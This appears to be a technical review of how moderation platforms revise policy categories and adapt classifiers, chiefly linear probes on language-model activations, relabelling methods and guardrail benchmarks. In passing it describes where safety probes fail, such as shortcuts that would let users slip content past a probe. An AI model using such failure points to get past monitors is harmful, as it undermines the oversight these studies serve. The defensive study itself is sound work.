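In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, models given detailed rules and exceptions in the prompt flagged roughly half as many posts as those given only category descriptions, and their F1 scores were up to 25% higher. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, scored 0.14 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built on, and giving it the full policy did not close the gap.

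Accuracy also depended on how common violations were. On posts that resembled known violations, about a third of which broke the rules, the best model found 87% of the violations, and 80% of its flags were correct. On random posts, 2.7% of which broke the rules, it found 67% of the violations, and 55% of its flags were correct. A platform can therefore trust a model more to sort 2,000 old nudity examples than to find 50 nude drawings among 13,000 permitted posts. Even so, if the model found 45 of the drawings and wrongly flagged 1% of the other posts, people would have to check about 175 posts instead of 13,000.

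**Contradictory policies.** In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) relabelled the same posts under many policies to train a small moderation model. For each subject, such as hate speech, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects, they also made three to five small edits to each version, for instance by removing a protected group. This produced about 15 to 25 policies per subject, and the same post could violate one and be permitted under another. A model trained on these examples can't succeed by memorising which posts look bad, because the correct answer depends on the policy text.

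They could not afford to have people label every post under every policy, so they used a method called binocular labelling:

1. Write a policy and have a language model reword it without changing its meaning.
2. Have an automated labelling tool, powered by GPT-4, label the same posts under both wordings.
3. Review only the posts whose two labels differ, and clarify the policy where its wording caused the difference.
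4. Repeat until the two sets of labels match closely, with an F1 score above 0.9.

Comparing a tool's labels under two wordings of a new policy is a good way to find unclear wording before the policy takes effect. But if the tool misapplies an exemption in the same way under both wordings, the labels match and nobody reviews them. A team that uses this method should also have people check a random sample of the matching labels.

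The finished model scored 91% on the researchers' own hate speech test, and GPT-4o scored 87%. Both scored 84% on an outside benchmark, which is the fairer comparison because the labels for the researchers' test came from the same process as the model's training labels.

**Counterfactual labels.** *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, applies a similar idea to images and text. The team widened rules, narrowed them, added exemptions or changed the evidence they require, then recomputed the same example's label under the edited rule. An unsafe example might become safe because of a new exemption, or stay unsafe because the exemption doesn't apply to it. Examples whose labels stay the same are important because without them a model could learn to change its answer whenever a rule changes.

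The team also had to convert public data sets with different categories. It used a table to map the old labels to its own taxonomy, and a language model then checked each converted label against the new definitions. Examples with rejected labels were relabelled, and several models had to agree on ambiguous cases. The models' safe-or-unsafe labels were more than 90% accurate on a set of examples labelled by people.

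Following changed rules proved harder. SingGuard, which was trained for this task, was 74% accurate on a test with newly supplied rules, compared with 65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. SingGuard still got about a quarter of the answers wrong, so its labels would need human checks after a policy change.

A probe trained on a language model's labels also learns that model's mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu used labels from GPT-5-Nano, which matched human labels on 92–93% of examples, to correct their classifiers. When they scored the corrected classifiers against the human labels, accuracy had moved towards GPT-5-Nano's level in almost every case. Two classifiers that had started above that level became less accurate.

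*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes Google's method for using a small number of expert labels where they help most. A language model first labels a large pool of examples. Software then groups similar examples and finds where those labelled as violations overlap with those labelled as permitted. Experts label only these confusing cases. The team fine-tunes the model on the expert labels and repeats the process with new confusing cases until agreement with the experts stops improving.

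With 250 to 450 expert labels over five or six rounds, a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts improved by 55–65%. Google reported that the method could reduce training data by a factor of up to 10,000. These results are for fine-tuned language models, so a probe might need a different number of labels.

The method suits a redefinition because the first round of labels can follow the new policy. For Adult nudity, confusing cases might include a photograph of a life-drawing class or an advert for cosmetic surgery. Experts would decide how the medical and educational exemption applies to these cases, and ordinary reviewers could use those decisions as worked examples.

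*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) provides further evidence for concentrating on difficult cases. On a test with many known failures, a model did better when given 50 examples chosen by disagreement than when given a set seven times as large. The gains were smaller for a mature policy. In one sample, human experts also disagreed more about the selected cases, so a single expert's answer may not settle them.

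A probe trained mainly on confusing cases may give misleading probabilities for ordinary posts, because those cases don't represent live traffic. The team should therefore choose the probe's threshold using a separate random sample of live traffic.

### Keeping old mistakes out of new labels

Lin and colleagues note that most teams that maintain benchmarks relabel from scratch, partly to avoid carrying old errors forward. Mapillary's makers did this when they revised its classes. The alternative is to show reviewers the old label, which seems efficient because if a post is already labelled Violence, they only have to choose between Graphic injury and Threats.

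Suppose 30 of the 600 unsorted Violence posts were never violent, including one that shows a hard tackle in a football match. If the form offers only Graphic injury and Threats, the reviewer has to choose a wrong answer. Adding "no violation" helps, but a reviewer who sees that a colleague chose Violence may still look for a reason to agree.

Conditioning has the same weakness. A classifier might correctly predict that the football photograph contains no violation, but conditioning would rule out that answer because of the old label. Filtering would discard the correct prediction, which wastes an example but does not add a wrong label.

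An early answer can also bias a language model's later reasoning. *SingGuard* reports that after its model output "safe" or "unsafe", the reasoning that followed might justify that answer instead of checking the policy. The paper changes the model's training so that the first word has less influence on the final decision. This is a reason to leave the old label out of the prompt when a language model relabels examples.

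It is better to use the old label to check the new one afterwards. Reviewers see the post and the full list of version 2 categories, but not the old label. Software then compares their answer with the crosswalk. If a reviewer chooses "no violation" for an old Violence post, the software finds a 0 in the crosswalk for that combination. The old label or the reviewer may be wrong, or the crosswalk may have missed something, such as fights without visible injuries. An expert can look at the post and decide which.

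Having two people label each post without seeing each other's answers catches more mistakes. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two researchers labelled all 4,000 posts this way, and a third settled the disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the first two sets of labels was 0.813.

Having two reviewers label each post and a third settle disagreements can reduce labelling mistakes. If 600 posts each need a yes-or-no label and each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, one reviewer would mislabel about 60 posts. Two reviewers would agree on about 492 posts, of which about 6 would be wrong, and disagree on about 108. The third reviewer would get about 11 of those wrong. The total falls from about 60 mistakes to about 17, but the number of reviews rises from 600 to about 1,308.

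This works only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if both see the old label or share outdated guidance. Two runs of the same language model are also unlikely to make independent mistakes.

A team that can't review everything this way can start with a random sample. Reviewers might label 100 of the 600 Violence posts without seeing the old labels, with an expert checking any conflicts. If several old labels are wrong, the other 500 posts should be reviewed the same way. If none are, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, or up to 15 wrong labels among those 500. The team can then decide whether removing them justifies at least 500 more blind reviews.

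## Deciding which probes to refit

Refitting a linear probe on revised labels takes little computing time, but the new weights change the score of every post, including posts whose labels stayed the same. Before refitting, it is worth checking which probes the revision affects and whether a smaller fix would be enough.

### From a changed clause to a list of probes

The label records link each clause to the examples that cite it, and the training data links each example to the probes trained on it. A team can follow these links from a changed clause to every probe it might affect. A probe is a candidate for refitting if any of its positives or negatives has changed.

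If all the probes share one pool of examples, a post is a positive for its own category's probe and a negative for the others. Comparing category names would then mark every probe for refitting after every revision, so the team should instead compare each probe's yes-or-no labels before and after the revision.

Suppose version 2 had split Violence and changed nothing else. The Drug sales probe has 3,000 violent posts among its negatives, and they are still negatives after the split. The split can reach this probe anyway, in three ways:

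- **New findings.** A reviewer who is sorting violent posts notices that one also advertises drugs. Its label for the Drug sales probe changes from 0 to 1.
- **Dropped examples.** The team discards the 600 violent posts without clause records, so the Drug sales probe loses 600 negatives.
- **Sampling by category.** The team trains the probe on 1,000 negatives, with an equal number from each of the other groups. Before the split there are four groups (Violence, Weapon sales, Adult nudity and "no violation") with 250 posts each. Afterwards there are five groups with 200 each, so violent posts rise from 25% of the negatives to 40%, and permitted posts fall from 25% to 20%.

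The third is the easiest to overlook because no labels change. The team can prevent it by fixing the share of permitted posts instead of letting the number of categories determine that share.

The training formula shows how changed labels affect a probe. When training has finished, the contributions (y_i − p_i)h_i add up to about zero, which is why w has stopped moving. Changing some labels leaves every score p_i as it was, so the new sum is:

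Σ (new y_i − old y_i) h_i

Only relabelled examples contribute to this sum. If 50 nude drawings become violations and 300 medical images become permitted, the first step of a refit moves w towards the drawings' activations and away from those of the medical images. (This ignores regularisation, a common extra penalty on large weights.)

A single softmax classifier has to be refitted as a whole, because its outputs share a denominator. Suppose the exponentials for a drug advert are 6 for Drug sales and 4 for all other categories combined, which gives Drug sales a probability of 0.60. If splitting Violence replaces its term of 1 with two terms that add up to 3, the denominator rises from 10 to 12 and the probability of Drug sales falls to 0.50. With a threshold of 0.55, the classifier would stop flagging the advert, although the drug policy hasn't changed. Training also uses these probabilities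 to adjust each output's weights, so the old weights for Drug sales are no longer the best ones.

### Keep, recalibrate or refit

For each candidate whose category still exists, the team can run the following procedure on test examples that it has relabelled under version 2:

1. Score the examples with the old probe. Calculate the miss rate and the false positive rate at the current threshold, for the whole test set and again for the kinds of content that the revision affects.
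2. If the rates are acceptable for both, keep the probe.
3. If not, choose a new threshold on half the examples and measure the error rates on the other half. If they are acceptable, recalibrate.
4. Otherwise, refit the probe on the revised labels, choose a threshold for it and measure again.
5. If the new probe also fails, check the labels, try activations from other layers, or consider whether the content contains the information that the clause depends on.

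Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested something close to these three options, though not on a policy revision. The original probes were trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from public data sets, with thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests. Schwarz then applied them to 70 pairs of requests. Each pair shared a topic, but one request asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Applying the probes to these pairs resembles adding an exemption for legitimate work to an existing policy.

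The table covers the three models on which Schwarz also trained new classifiers. The error is the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate, so guessing would give 50%. The first row is calculated from the published counts.

| Option | Average error |
|---|---|
| Keep the probe and its threshold | 44–50% |
| Keep the probe and choose a new threshold | 23–33% |
| Train a new classifier on labelled pairs | 4–11% |

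Recalibrating helped, but removing most of the remaining error required training new classifiers. Not all of that improvement came from the labels, since the new classifiers used activations from a different token position and some were nonlinear. A classifier that used only word counts also reached 12% error after training on the pairs. Language models wrote the requests, so differences in wording may have made the two kinds easier to tell apart than in real traffic.

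The test also shows why the first step needs separate results for the affected content. At the original thresholds, probes on all five models blocked at most 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts, many of which contained alarming words, but blocked 69–99% of the legitimate requests in the pairs. A team that had checked only the harmless prompts would have kept probes that blocked most of the newly exempt content.

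Recalibrating the threshold can restore the false positive rate of any probe, however bad. If a probe's scores were random, a threshold that flagged 5% of permitted posts would catch about 5% of violations. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* reports a similar case. The researchers trained probes on one benchmark of image-and-text requests and applied them to another. With the old thresholds, the probes flagged up to 79.5% of harmless requests. New thresholds reduced that to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6–14% of harmful requests, compared with 34–89% for probes trained on the second benchmark. Even thresholds chosen with the test labels did hardly any better. The third step should therefore always include the miss rate.

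When a candidate probe's new labels are complete, it is usually safest to refit it anyway and compare the old and new probes on the same test set. Recalibration is more useful when many labels are still undecided, because choosing a threshold takes far fewer labels than training new weights.

### When a new threshold is enough

A probe's direction w determines how it ranks images. The threshold splits that ranking in two, so moving the threshold can't change the ranking. Suppose each image has two numbers, one for visible nudity and one for how medical the setting looks. The old probe uses only the first, so w = (1, 0), and it flags scores above 2.

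| Image | Activation | Old score | Version 1 | If partial nudity becomes permitted | If medical images become permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach photograph | (1, 0) | 1 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Topless sunbather | (3, 0) | 3 | Violation | Permitted | Violation |
| Surgical photograph | (4, 4) | 4 | Violation | Violation | Permitted |
| Explicit photograph | (5, 0) | 5 | Violation | Violation | Violation |

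If the new policy permits partial nudity, the platform can raise the threshold to 3.5. The sunbather image then passes, and the other two violations stay flagged. Raising the threshold is enough here because the newly permitted image had the lowest score of the three.

If the new policy permits medical images instead, no threshold works, because the surgical photograph scores 4, between the scores of two images that are still violations. The probe needs a new direction, such as w = (1, −1), which subtracts the medical number from the nudity number. The scores become 1, 3, 0 and 5, and a threshold of 2 classifies all four images correctly.

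The same reasoning applies when a definition widens. If the old probe learned to give nude drawings low scores, a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag many permitted photographs. Real activations have thousands of numbers without convenient names, so a team can't tell from the weights whether moving the threshold will work, but it can plot the old scores of the relabelled examples. If those examples lie next to the old threshold, moving it may be enough. If they are mixed in with examples whose labels stayed the same, the direction is wrong, so the probe needs refitting.

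Schwarz's pairs had the second problem in a milder form. The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83–93% of pairs, so the probes had learned something relevant. But a harmful request in one pair often scored lower than a legitimate request in another, and a deployed probe has to use one threshold for all requests.

### Splits need siblings as negatives

A split always requires new probes, since the old Violence probe never learned to distinguish injuries from threats. A probe for a narrow category may need few examples, but it may also fail to learn the category at all.

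Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harmful request, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned from the activations at every token of 10 harmful prompts and 10 ordinary instructions. On held-out data from Llama 3.1 8B, the mean accuracy was 0.90. (Each held-out set was tiny, about two prompts' worth of tokens.)

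The 55 directions were nearly the same. At all but one of the model's layers, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 weight vectors. When the researchers grouped the probes by the similarity of their weights, the groups were unrelated to the data set's broader categories. The words that triggered the probes also overlapped. Nine of the ten highest-scoring words for the weapons probe at one layer were also in the top ten for the data theft probe at another, including "spokesman", "Halifax" and "experience".

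The likely reason is that all 55 probes had harmless prompts as their only negatives. The direction from harmless prompts to weapons prompts has two parts, one that all harmful requests share and one that is specific to weapons. If the shared part has length 5, and the specific parts each have length 1 and are at right angles to it and to each other, the cosine similarity between any two of the directions is 25/26, or about 0.96, where 1 means identical. A probe can then separate weapons prompts from cooking tips using the shared part alone. Shah and colleagues did not report whether the weapons probe rejects racial hate prompts, but with directions this similar it probably doesn't.

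Changing the negatives can change a probe's direction considerably. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) compared directions for pain and for negative emotion in language models. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 when both were contrasted with neutral sentences, but only 0.14 when both were contrasted with a pool of sentences about fear, anger and other unpleasant things. The same geometry applies to moderation probes, because subtracting the average of related content removes what the categories have in common.

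Other studies have found more distinct directions even with harmless prompts as the baseline. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the direction for harmfulness varies more between risk categories than the direction for refusal does. They measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and refusal at the end of the whole prompt, so the choice of token may affect how well sibling categories separate. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.252 between the directions for harmful requests and for requests about the model itself. A linear classifier separated these two groups perfectly, but the groups have much less in common than two kinds of violence do.

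This suggests that even if activations contain the information needed to separate siblings, a probe won't use it unless its training examples require it. The Graphic injury probe should therefore have threats among its negatives, and the Threats probe should have injuries. Posts that contain both are positives for both probes.

In the running example, the clause records provide 1,700 positives for the Graphic injury probe and 700 posts that contain only a threat. Those 700 posts and the 17,000 non-violent examples are the probe's 17,700 negatives. A probe that flagged all 700 threats but no other negatives would have a false positive rate of only about 4%, so the team should measure errors on the threats separately. It can also give those posts more weight in training.

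Using only siblings as negatives would also be a mistake, because the probe would never learn to score ordinary content such as a holiday photograph. An untested alternative is to keep the old Violence probe as a first stage, train the new probes only on violent posts, and run them only on posts that the old probe flags. The new probes then could not add false alarms on ordinary content, but they would miss any violence that the old probe misses.

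### Merges: combine the old probes or fit a new one

A merge leaves the platform with two working probes for one new category. The platform can keep using both and flag a post if either probe's score exceeds that probe's threshold. This is often called taking the maximum, although a literal maximum makes sense only if the two scores are on the same scale. If the Weapon sales threshold is 0.9 and the Drug sales threshold is 0.4, a single shared threshold would not suit both probes.

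Combining probes catches at least as many violations as before, because a weapon advert that the first probe misses may still trigger the second. The false positives add up too. If each probe flags 1% of permitted posts, the combined rate depends on how much the flags overlap:

| Overlap between false positives | Combined rate |
|---|---|
| Both probes flag the same posts | 1% |
| The flags are independent | 1.99% |
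| The probes never flag the same post | 2% |

To guarantee a combined rate of 1%, the platform can tighten each threshold to 0.5%, though the probes will then miss more violations. It can also divide the 1% unevenly and give more of it to the probe that would lose more violations. A less cautious method is to raise both thresholds until the pair flags 1% of a sample of permitted posts, which accounts for the actual overlap. Small samples are a problem in either case, because 0.5% is 90 posts out of 18,000 but only 2 out of 400.

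The merge also removes some false positives. The Weapon sales probe wrongly flagged 190 of 19,000 posts under version 1. If 60 of those were drug adverts, they now belong to Regulated goods and the flags are correct. That leaves 130 false positives among 18,000 negatives. If the Drug sales probe has the same figures, the two together wrongly flag at most 260 of the 18,000 negatives, or 1.4%.

The false positive rate can rise much further when more probes are combined. Shah and colleagues combined all 55 of theirs by taking the maximum. If each had a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate could be as high as 55%, or about 42% if the errors were independent. Their combined classifier had a mean accuracy of 0.65 on new data, and at the model's first and last layers it mostly missed harmful prompts. The permitted examples in that test were school mathematics problems, which hardly resemble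 harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms on borderline content.

The other option is to fit one new probe to the merged labels, which are already complete after an exact merge. This probe needs only one threshold, but its single direction has to separate both kinds of advert from everything else. If permitted posts were at 0 on some line, weapon adverts at +3 and drug adverts at −3, two probes could flag both ends but a single linear probe on that line could not. With thousands of dimensions, another direction usually works, but the team should check the miss rate for weapons and drugs separately.

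It would make sense for the invented platform to run the tightened pair from the day version 2 takes effect and replace it if a new probe does better on the same test set. Even then, the pair is worth keeping if the platform wants to know which kind of advert it has found.

### Putting the definition in the prompt

Another way to adapt a probe is to change the text that the monitored model processes along with the content. Tillman and Mossing (2025) call this prompted probing in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They ended the text given to a version of GPT-4o with a question, such as whether a passage contained violence. Their probe used the activation after that question, as one of Anthropic's early probes did.

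The researchers' tests included harassment and violence, using 2,610 passages that experts at OpenAI had labelled. Prompted probes outperformed ordinary probes, especially when there were few training examples. They also did at least as well when trained on English and tested on other languages, or trained on single messages and tested on conversations. With enough labels, they could beat the model's own yes-or-no answer.

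Most of the benefit came from the question after the passage. Adding a description before the passage helped only slightly and takes much more computation, because the model has to process the whole passage again for each category. For a 500-token post, five categories and 30 tokens of instructions per category, the model processes 2,650 tokens instead of 650. Even using only the question takes more computation than an ordinary probe.

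Tillman and Mossing did not test changed definitions, so their results don't show whether a platform can handle a redefinition by editing the prompt and leaving the probe alone. Their prompts gave only the name of the category. Adult nudity keeps its name in version 2, so a prompt like theirs would stay the same, and so would every score. The platform would have to write the new definition into the prompt, including the exemption and the rule on drawings.

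There is little reason to expect the old probe to follow that definition, since the probes that Sadhu and colleagues tested made almost no use of a rule in the text. A change in the scores would be weak evidence that the model had applied the new rule, because a new prompt moves the activations and some of them will cross the threshold either way. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence*, replacing the user's request with neutral or unrelated text flipped 6–32% of a fixed probe's decisions on public benchmarks, even where the request did not help the probe rank the examples.

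A team can test an edited prompt with little effort on the posts whose labels changed. Scores for medical images should fall and scores for nude drawings should rise, while other scores stay about the same. If that doesn't happen, the team needs to refit the probe. Prompted probing may still be useful then, because it should reduce the number of new labels the refit needs.

### Exemptions and what probes actually detect

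Exemptions are hard for probes because exempt content usually resembles forbidden content. A surgical photograph contains nudity, and a toxicology lecture contains the names of poisons. A probe can do well on old test sets by detecting nudity or the names of poisons without learning to tell exempt content from forbidden content.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes for unsafe text requests, at their default threshold, flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the training data set caught only 19–34% of toxic prompts in another data set, and raising it to flag fewer harmless requests would have missed even more toxic prompts.

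Adding exempt examples to the negatives may not be enough to fix the problem. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied probes that monitor conversations about chemical and biological weapons. False alarms persisted even though earlier training data included many harmless scientific discussions. The researchers traced part of the problem to the way probes combine scores across a text. Constitutional Classifiers++, for example, gave most weight in training to the highest-scoring positions, so a few technical terms could decide the result.

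Their method keeps that system's averaging over windows of 16 tokens, but then averages the eight highest-scoring windows instead of relying mainly on the highest. Suppose one window mentions a nerve agent and scores 10, while the next seven score −2. The maximum is 10, but the average of the eight is −0.5, so one alarming phrase no longer triggers the probe. The training also penalises uneven scores within harmless conversations. At a 1% false positive rate, the new probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes.

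The method helps with exempt content that mentions a sensitive term in passing. It still performs poorly on long professional conversations that use technical terms throughout, because many windows score highly. A medical exemption would often cover these conversations.

A refit is also a chance to change which activations the probe uses. He et al. compared the running total that each layer passes to the next with the outputs of two components inside each layer. For chemical weapons, probes on the output of one of these components, the feed-forward network, scored 7–12 percentage points higher than probes on the running total, on a measure that emphasises low false positive rates. A team whose refitted probe fails should therefore try other activations before concluding that a linear probe can't learn the exemption.

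For images, the most useful recent evidence is again from November 2026. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence* found that probes could often predict safety labels from the image alone or the text alone, even when the correct answer was supposed to depend on both. One test paired each photograph with a harmful and a harmless request. A probe given a blank grey image instead of the photograph still reached an AUROC of 0.96.

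They then built groups of four examples by pairing a safe scene and a hazardous scene each with a request to describe it and a request to act on it. Only acting on the hazardous scene was unsafe, so a probe that used only the scene or only the request could rank that example first in at most half of the groups. Linear probes on the middle layers of two models ranked it first in 96% and 93% of groups. A linear probe can therefore detect a combination of conditions from a model's activations. On the last layer, the figures fell to 83% and 56%. The requests for descriptions came from only eight templates, which may have made them easy to recognise.

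The medical exemption has the same structure:

| | Medical or educational setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Permitted | Violation |
| No nudity | Permitted | Permitted |

A platform should collect examples for all four cells. Without clothed patients and ordinary hospital scenes, a probe has less chance to learn what a medical setting looks like apart from nudity. The examples in each cell should also vary. If every exempt image is a labelled anatomy diagram, the probe may learn to exempt anything with labels and arrows, and a user could get pornography past it by adding them. The same table would also work for two separate probes, one for nudity and one for medical settings, combined by a written rule.

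Some exemptions depend on facts that aren't in the post. Two identical photographs of a patient might have different labels because one comes from a hospital's verified account and the other from a stranger who copied it. Their activations are also identical, so any probe gives them the same score, even after refitting. The platform would have to check the account separately or send such posts to a reviewer.

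## Probing stable facts and letting rules define the categories

The Adult nudity probe needs refitting under version 2 because each of its training labels combines what an image shows with whether the policy allows it, and the revision changed what the policy allows. If the platform trained separate probes for nudity, drawings and medical or educational settings, it could compute the category from their outputs with a written rule. Many revisions could then be handled by editing the rule, without retraining the probes.

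### The old and new nudity rules

With each fact either true or false for an image, the two versions of the policy become:

Version 1: violation = nudity AND NOT drawing

Version 2: violation = nudity AND NOT medical or educational setting

Suppose the platform had stored these three facts for all 20,000 examples:

| Nudity | Drawing | Medical or educational | Examples | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
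| Yes | No | No | 1,700 | Violation | Violation |
| Yes | No | Yes | 300 | Violation | Permitted |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50 | Permitted | Violation |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 | Permitted | Permitted |
| No | Either | Either | 17,930 | Permitted | Permitted |

A label flips if the image contains nudity and exactly one of the other two facts is true. Software can find those 350 examples by running both rules and comparing the results, so nobody has to review them again. Category labels alone left 15,000 examples undecided for this probe.

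This design saves work only after the facts have been recorded. If the platform adopts it during the move to version 2, it still has to resolve those 15,000 examples first, so the benefit starts with version 3.

### PolicyShiftBench: one set of facts, 42 policies

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, labelled an image benchmark this way. PolicyShiftBench covers seven categories, including nudity, violence, regulated goods and privacy. Three vision-language models answered 53 yes-or-no questions about each of 8,973 images, such as whether it shows a licence plate or has a medical purpose, and the majority answer became the stored fact. The models never judged whether an image broke a policy. Executable rules did that, and four of the nudity policies treat exposed genitals or female nipples differently:

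| Policy | Exposed genitals or female nipples are a violation |
|---|---|
| Family site | Always |
| General social media | Unless the image is art, or shows cultural or sporting nudity |
| Medical reference | Unless the image is medical or educational |
| Creative community | Unless the image is art, or medical or educational |

Song and colleagues wrote 28 policies for testing and another 14 for training. When they added a policy, they had to write a rule but didn't have to relabel any images.

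All three models agreed on 97.5% of the 475,569 answers and split two to one on the other 11,882. High agreement is unsurprising because most of the questions are easy, such as whether a photograph of a steak contains a licence plate. The split votes average 1.3 per image and may well concern the facts that decide close cases. People who saw the final labels judged 95% of them reasonable, while those who applied the policies without seeing the labels matched them 88–90% of the time.

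Writing a policy as a rule can also introduce mistakes. The general social media policy's description allows medical and educational content, but its executable rule has no medical exemption. The rule therefore classifies a medical photograph of a breast as a violation, and someone reading the description could reasonably disagree. Policy writers should check a rule's output on a few dozen difficult posts before the rule goes live.

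### How well models follow a changed policy

The benchmark tests models that take the policy text as input. It has 2,000 questions about 265 images, and each question includes seven policies, one per category. The task is to determine whether the image breaks any of them. Half the questions use policies from the set that Song and colleagues used to train their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, and half use policies they held out.

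Accuracy alone can hide a failure to read the policy, so the benchmark also has a policy shift score. For each image and category, it takes every pair of questions whose correct answers differ:

score = pairs with both answers correct / all such pairs

The benchmark then averages these scores over all images and categories. A model that always answers "violation" gets half the questions right but scores 0 on policy shift. Flipping a coin for each question would give a policy shift score of about 25%. All figures below are percentages except the times.

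| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Policy shift score | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 50.7 | 4.8 | 0.27 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.2 | 58.0 | 27.4 | 0.54 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1 | 53.5 | 18.8 | 1.07 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 45.5 | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 78.3 | 50.6 | 5.96 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 1.6 | 0.28 s |
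| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 51.6 | 10.5 | 3.30 s |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 55.8 | 51.0 | 4.0 | 0.15 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 61.1 | 64.8 | 0.13 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 s |

The specialised guardrails (Llama Guard, GuardReasoner and SafeGuard-VL) all scored below chance, which means that they usually gave the same answer under both policies. SafeGuard-VL's result is surprising because, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), its developers rewarded it for correct verdicts under a supplied policy so that it would generalise to new ones. The general models did better, and newer versions may have improved further.

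PolicyShiftGuard is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL. It first trained on 3,000 examples with the policies in random order, so that it could not rely on their position. It then trained on 1,908 pairs of prompts. Each pair shows the same image, once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that permits it. Training penalized the model unless it gave the image a higher violation score under the blocking policy. Without that penalty, the larger model's F1 score fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

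Even so, Gemini was more accurate on the held-out policies. The larger PolicyShiftGuard did worst on a privacy policy for an identity-checking service, which blocks every image that does not contain an identity document or bank card. It answered only 15.3% of those questions correctly, compared with 92% for Gemini. The privacy policies in PolicyShiftGuard's training data all block images because of something they contain, so it had probably learned that pattern. A rule over stored facts can express the reversed policy by putting a single NOT before the condition.

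PolicyShiftGuard takes policy text as input and never outputs the facts. The benchmark is therefore evidence that facts and rules can produce labels for many policies, but it doesn't test whether probes can detect those facts.

### GAVEL: detecting the facts in activations

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such facts in text conversations. They defined 23 of these facts, which they call "cognitive elements". Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send money. Three are tasks, such as creating content, six are behaviours, such as making threats or posing as a human, and seven are topics, such as taxation.

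They collected the training activations in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts that show the element, such as threatening sentences.
2. The monitored model received each text with an instruction to think about the element while revising it.
3. As the model wrote its revision, software recorded the output of the attention component (which brings in information from other tokens) at a range of middle and later layers, and joined these outputs into one vector per token.

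Probes on attention outputs caught 95.5% of violations on average, compared with 82.3% for probes on feed-forward network outputs. Feed-forward outputs had worked best for He and colleagues' chemical weapons probes.

The classifier is a small recurrent network, which processes tokens in order and carries information forward, so it is more complex than a linear probe. It gives each element its own probability and can detect several on one token, but the training labels allow only one. For example, a threat that demands money is labeled as a threat and used as a negative example for sending money. The classifier still detected several elements on the same token in 54% of conversations, but some of these overlaps may be false because the figure is based on the classifier's own outputs.

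Boolean rules then combine the elements. An element usually counts as present if the classifier detects it anywhere in the conversation.

| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tax scam | Threaten AND taxation |
| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics |
| Phishing | Create content AND (click a link OR provide information OR personal information) |
| Racist content | Create content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) |

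Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, with 500 harmless conversations on closely related topics for each. The average AUROC was 0.99. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations caught and the share of harmless conversations passed, was 0.96, and the false positive rate was close to zero. A classifier trained directly on the nine misuse categories had an AUROC of 0.97, a balanced accuracy of 0.92 and a false positive rate of 7%.

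This comparison probably makes GAVEL look better than it is. The category classifier was trained only on malicious conversations, whereas an ordinary probe also learns from harmless ones. GPT-4.1 wrote both GAVEL's training texts and the test conversations, so the two may share a style. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of everyday conversations in one public data set and 0.8% in another, while the category classifier flagged 3% and 0%. A platform would need a second check if its filter flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations. GAVEL may flag these conversations because a rule can combine a threat in one part of a long conversation with a mention of tax in another.

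None of the nine rules contains a NOT, although the system allows it. The results therefore provide no evidence about exemptions, which the nudity rule depends on.

### Which updates need no retraining

Rozenfeld and colleagues present GAVEL as a way to update safeguards without retraining the monitored model or the detector. That holds only for changes that existing elements can express:

| Change | New data | Detector |
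|---|---|---|
| Combine existing elements differently, or drop one from a rule | None for training | Unchanged |
| Add an element | A few hundred texts and their activations | Retrain and set a threshold |
| Redefine an element | Revised texts and their activations | Retrain and check the threshold |
| Replace the monitored model | Same texts, new activations | Retrain and set new thresholds |

If the platform decides that emotional manipulation followed by a request to install software no longer counts as a romance scam, it deletes "download or install" from that rule. If it wants to prohibit fake medical advice, it needs a new element for health topics, because the original 23 elements do not include one. GAVEL trains one classifier on all its elements jointly, so adding an element can shift the scores for the others. Separate linear probes would avoid this problem.

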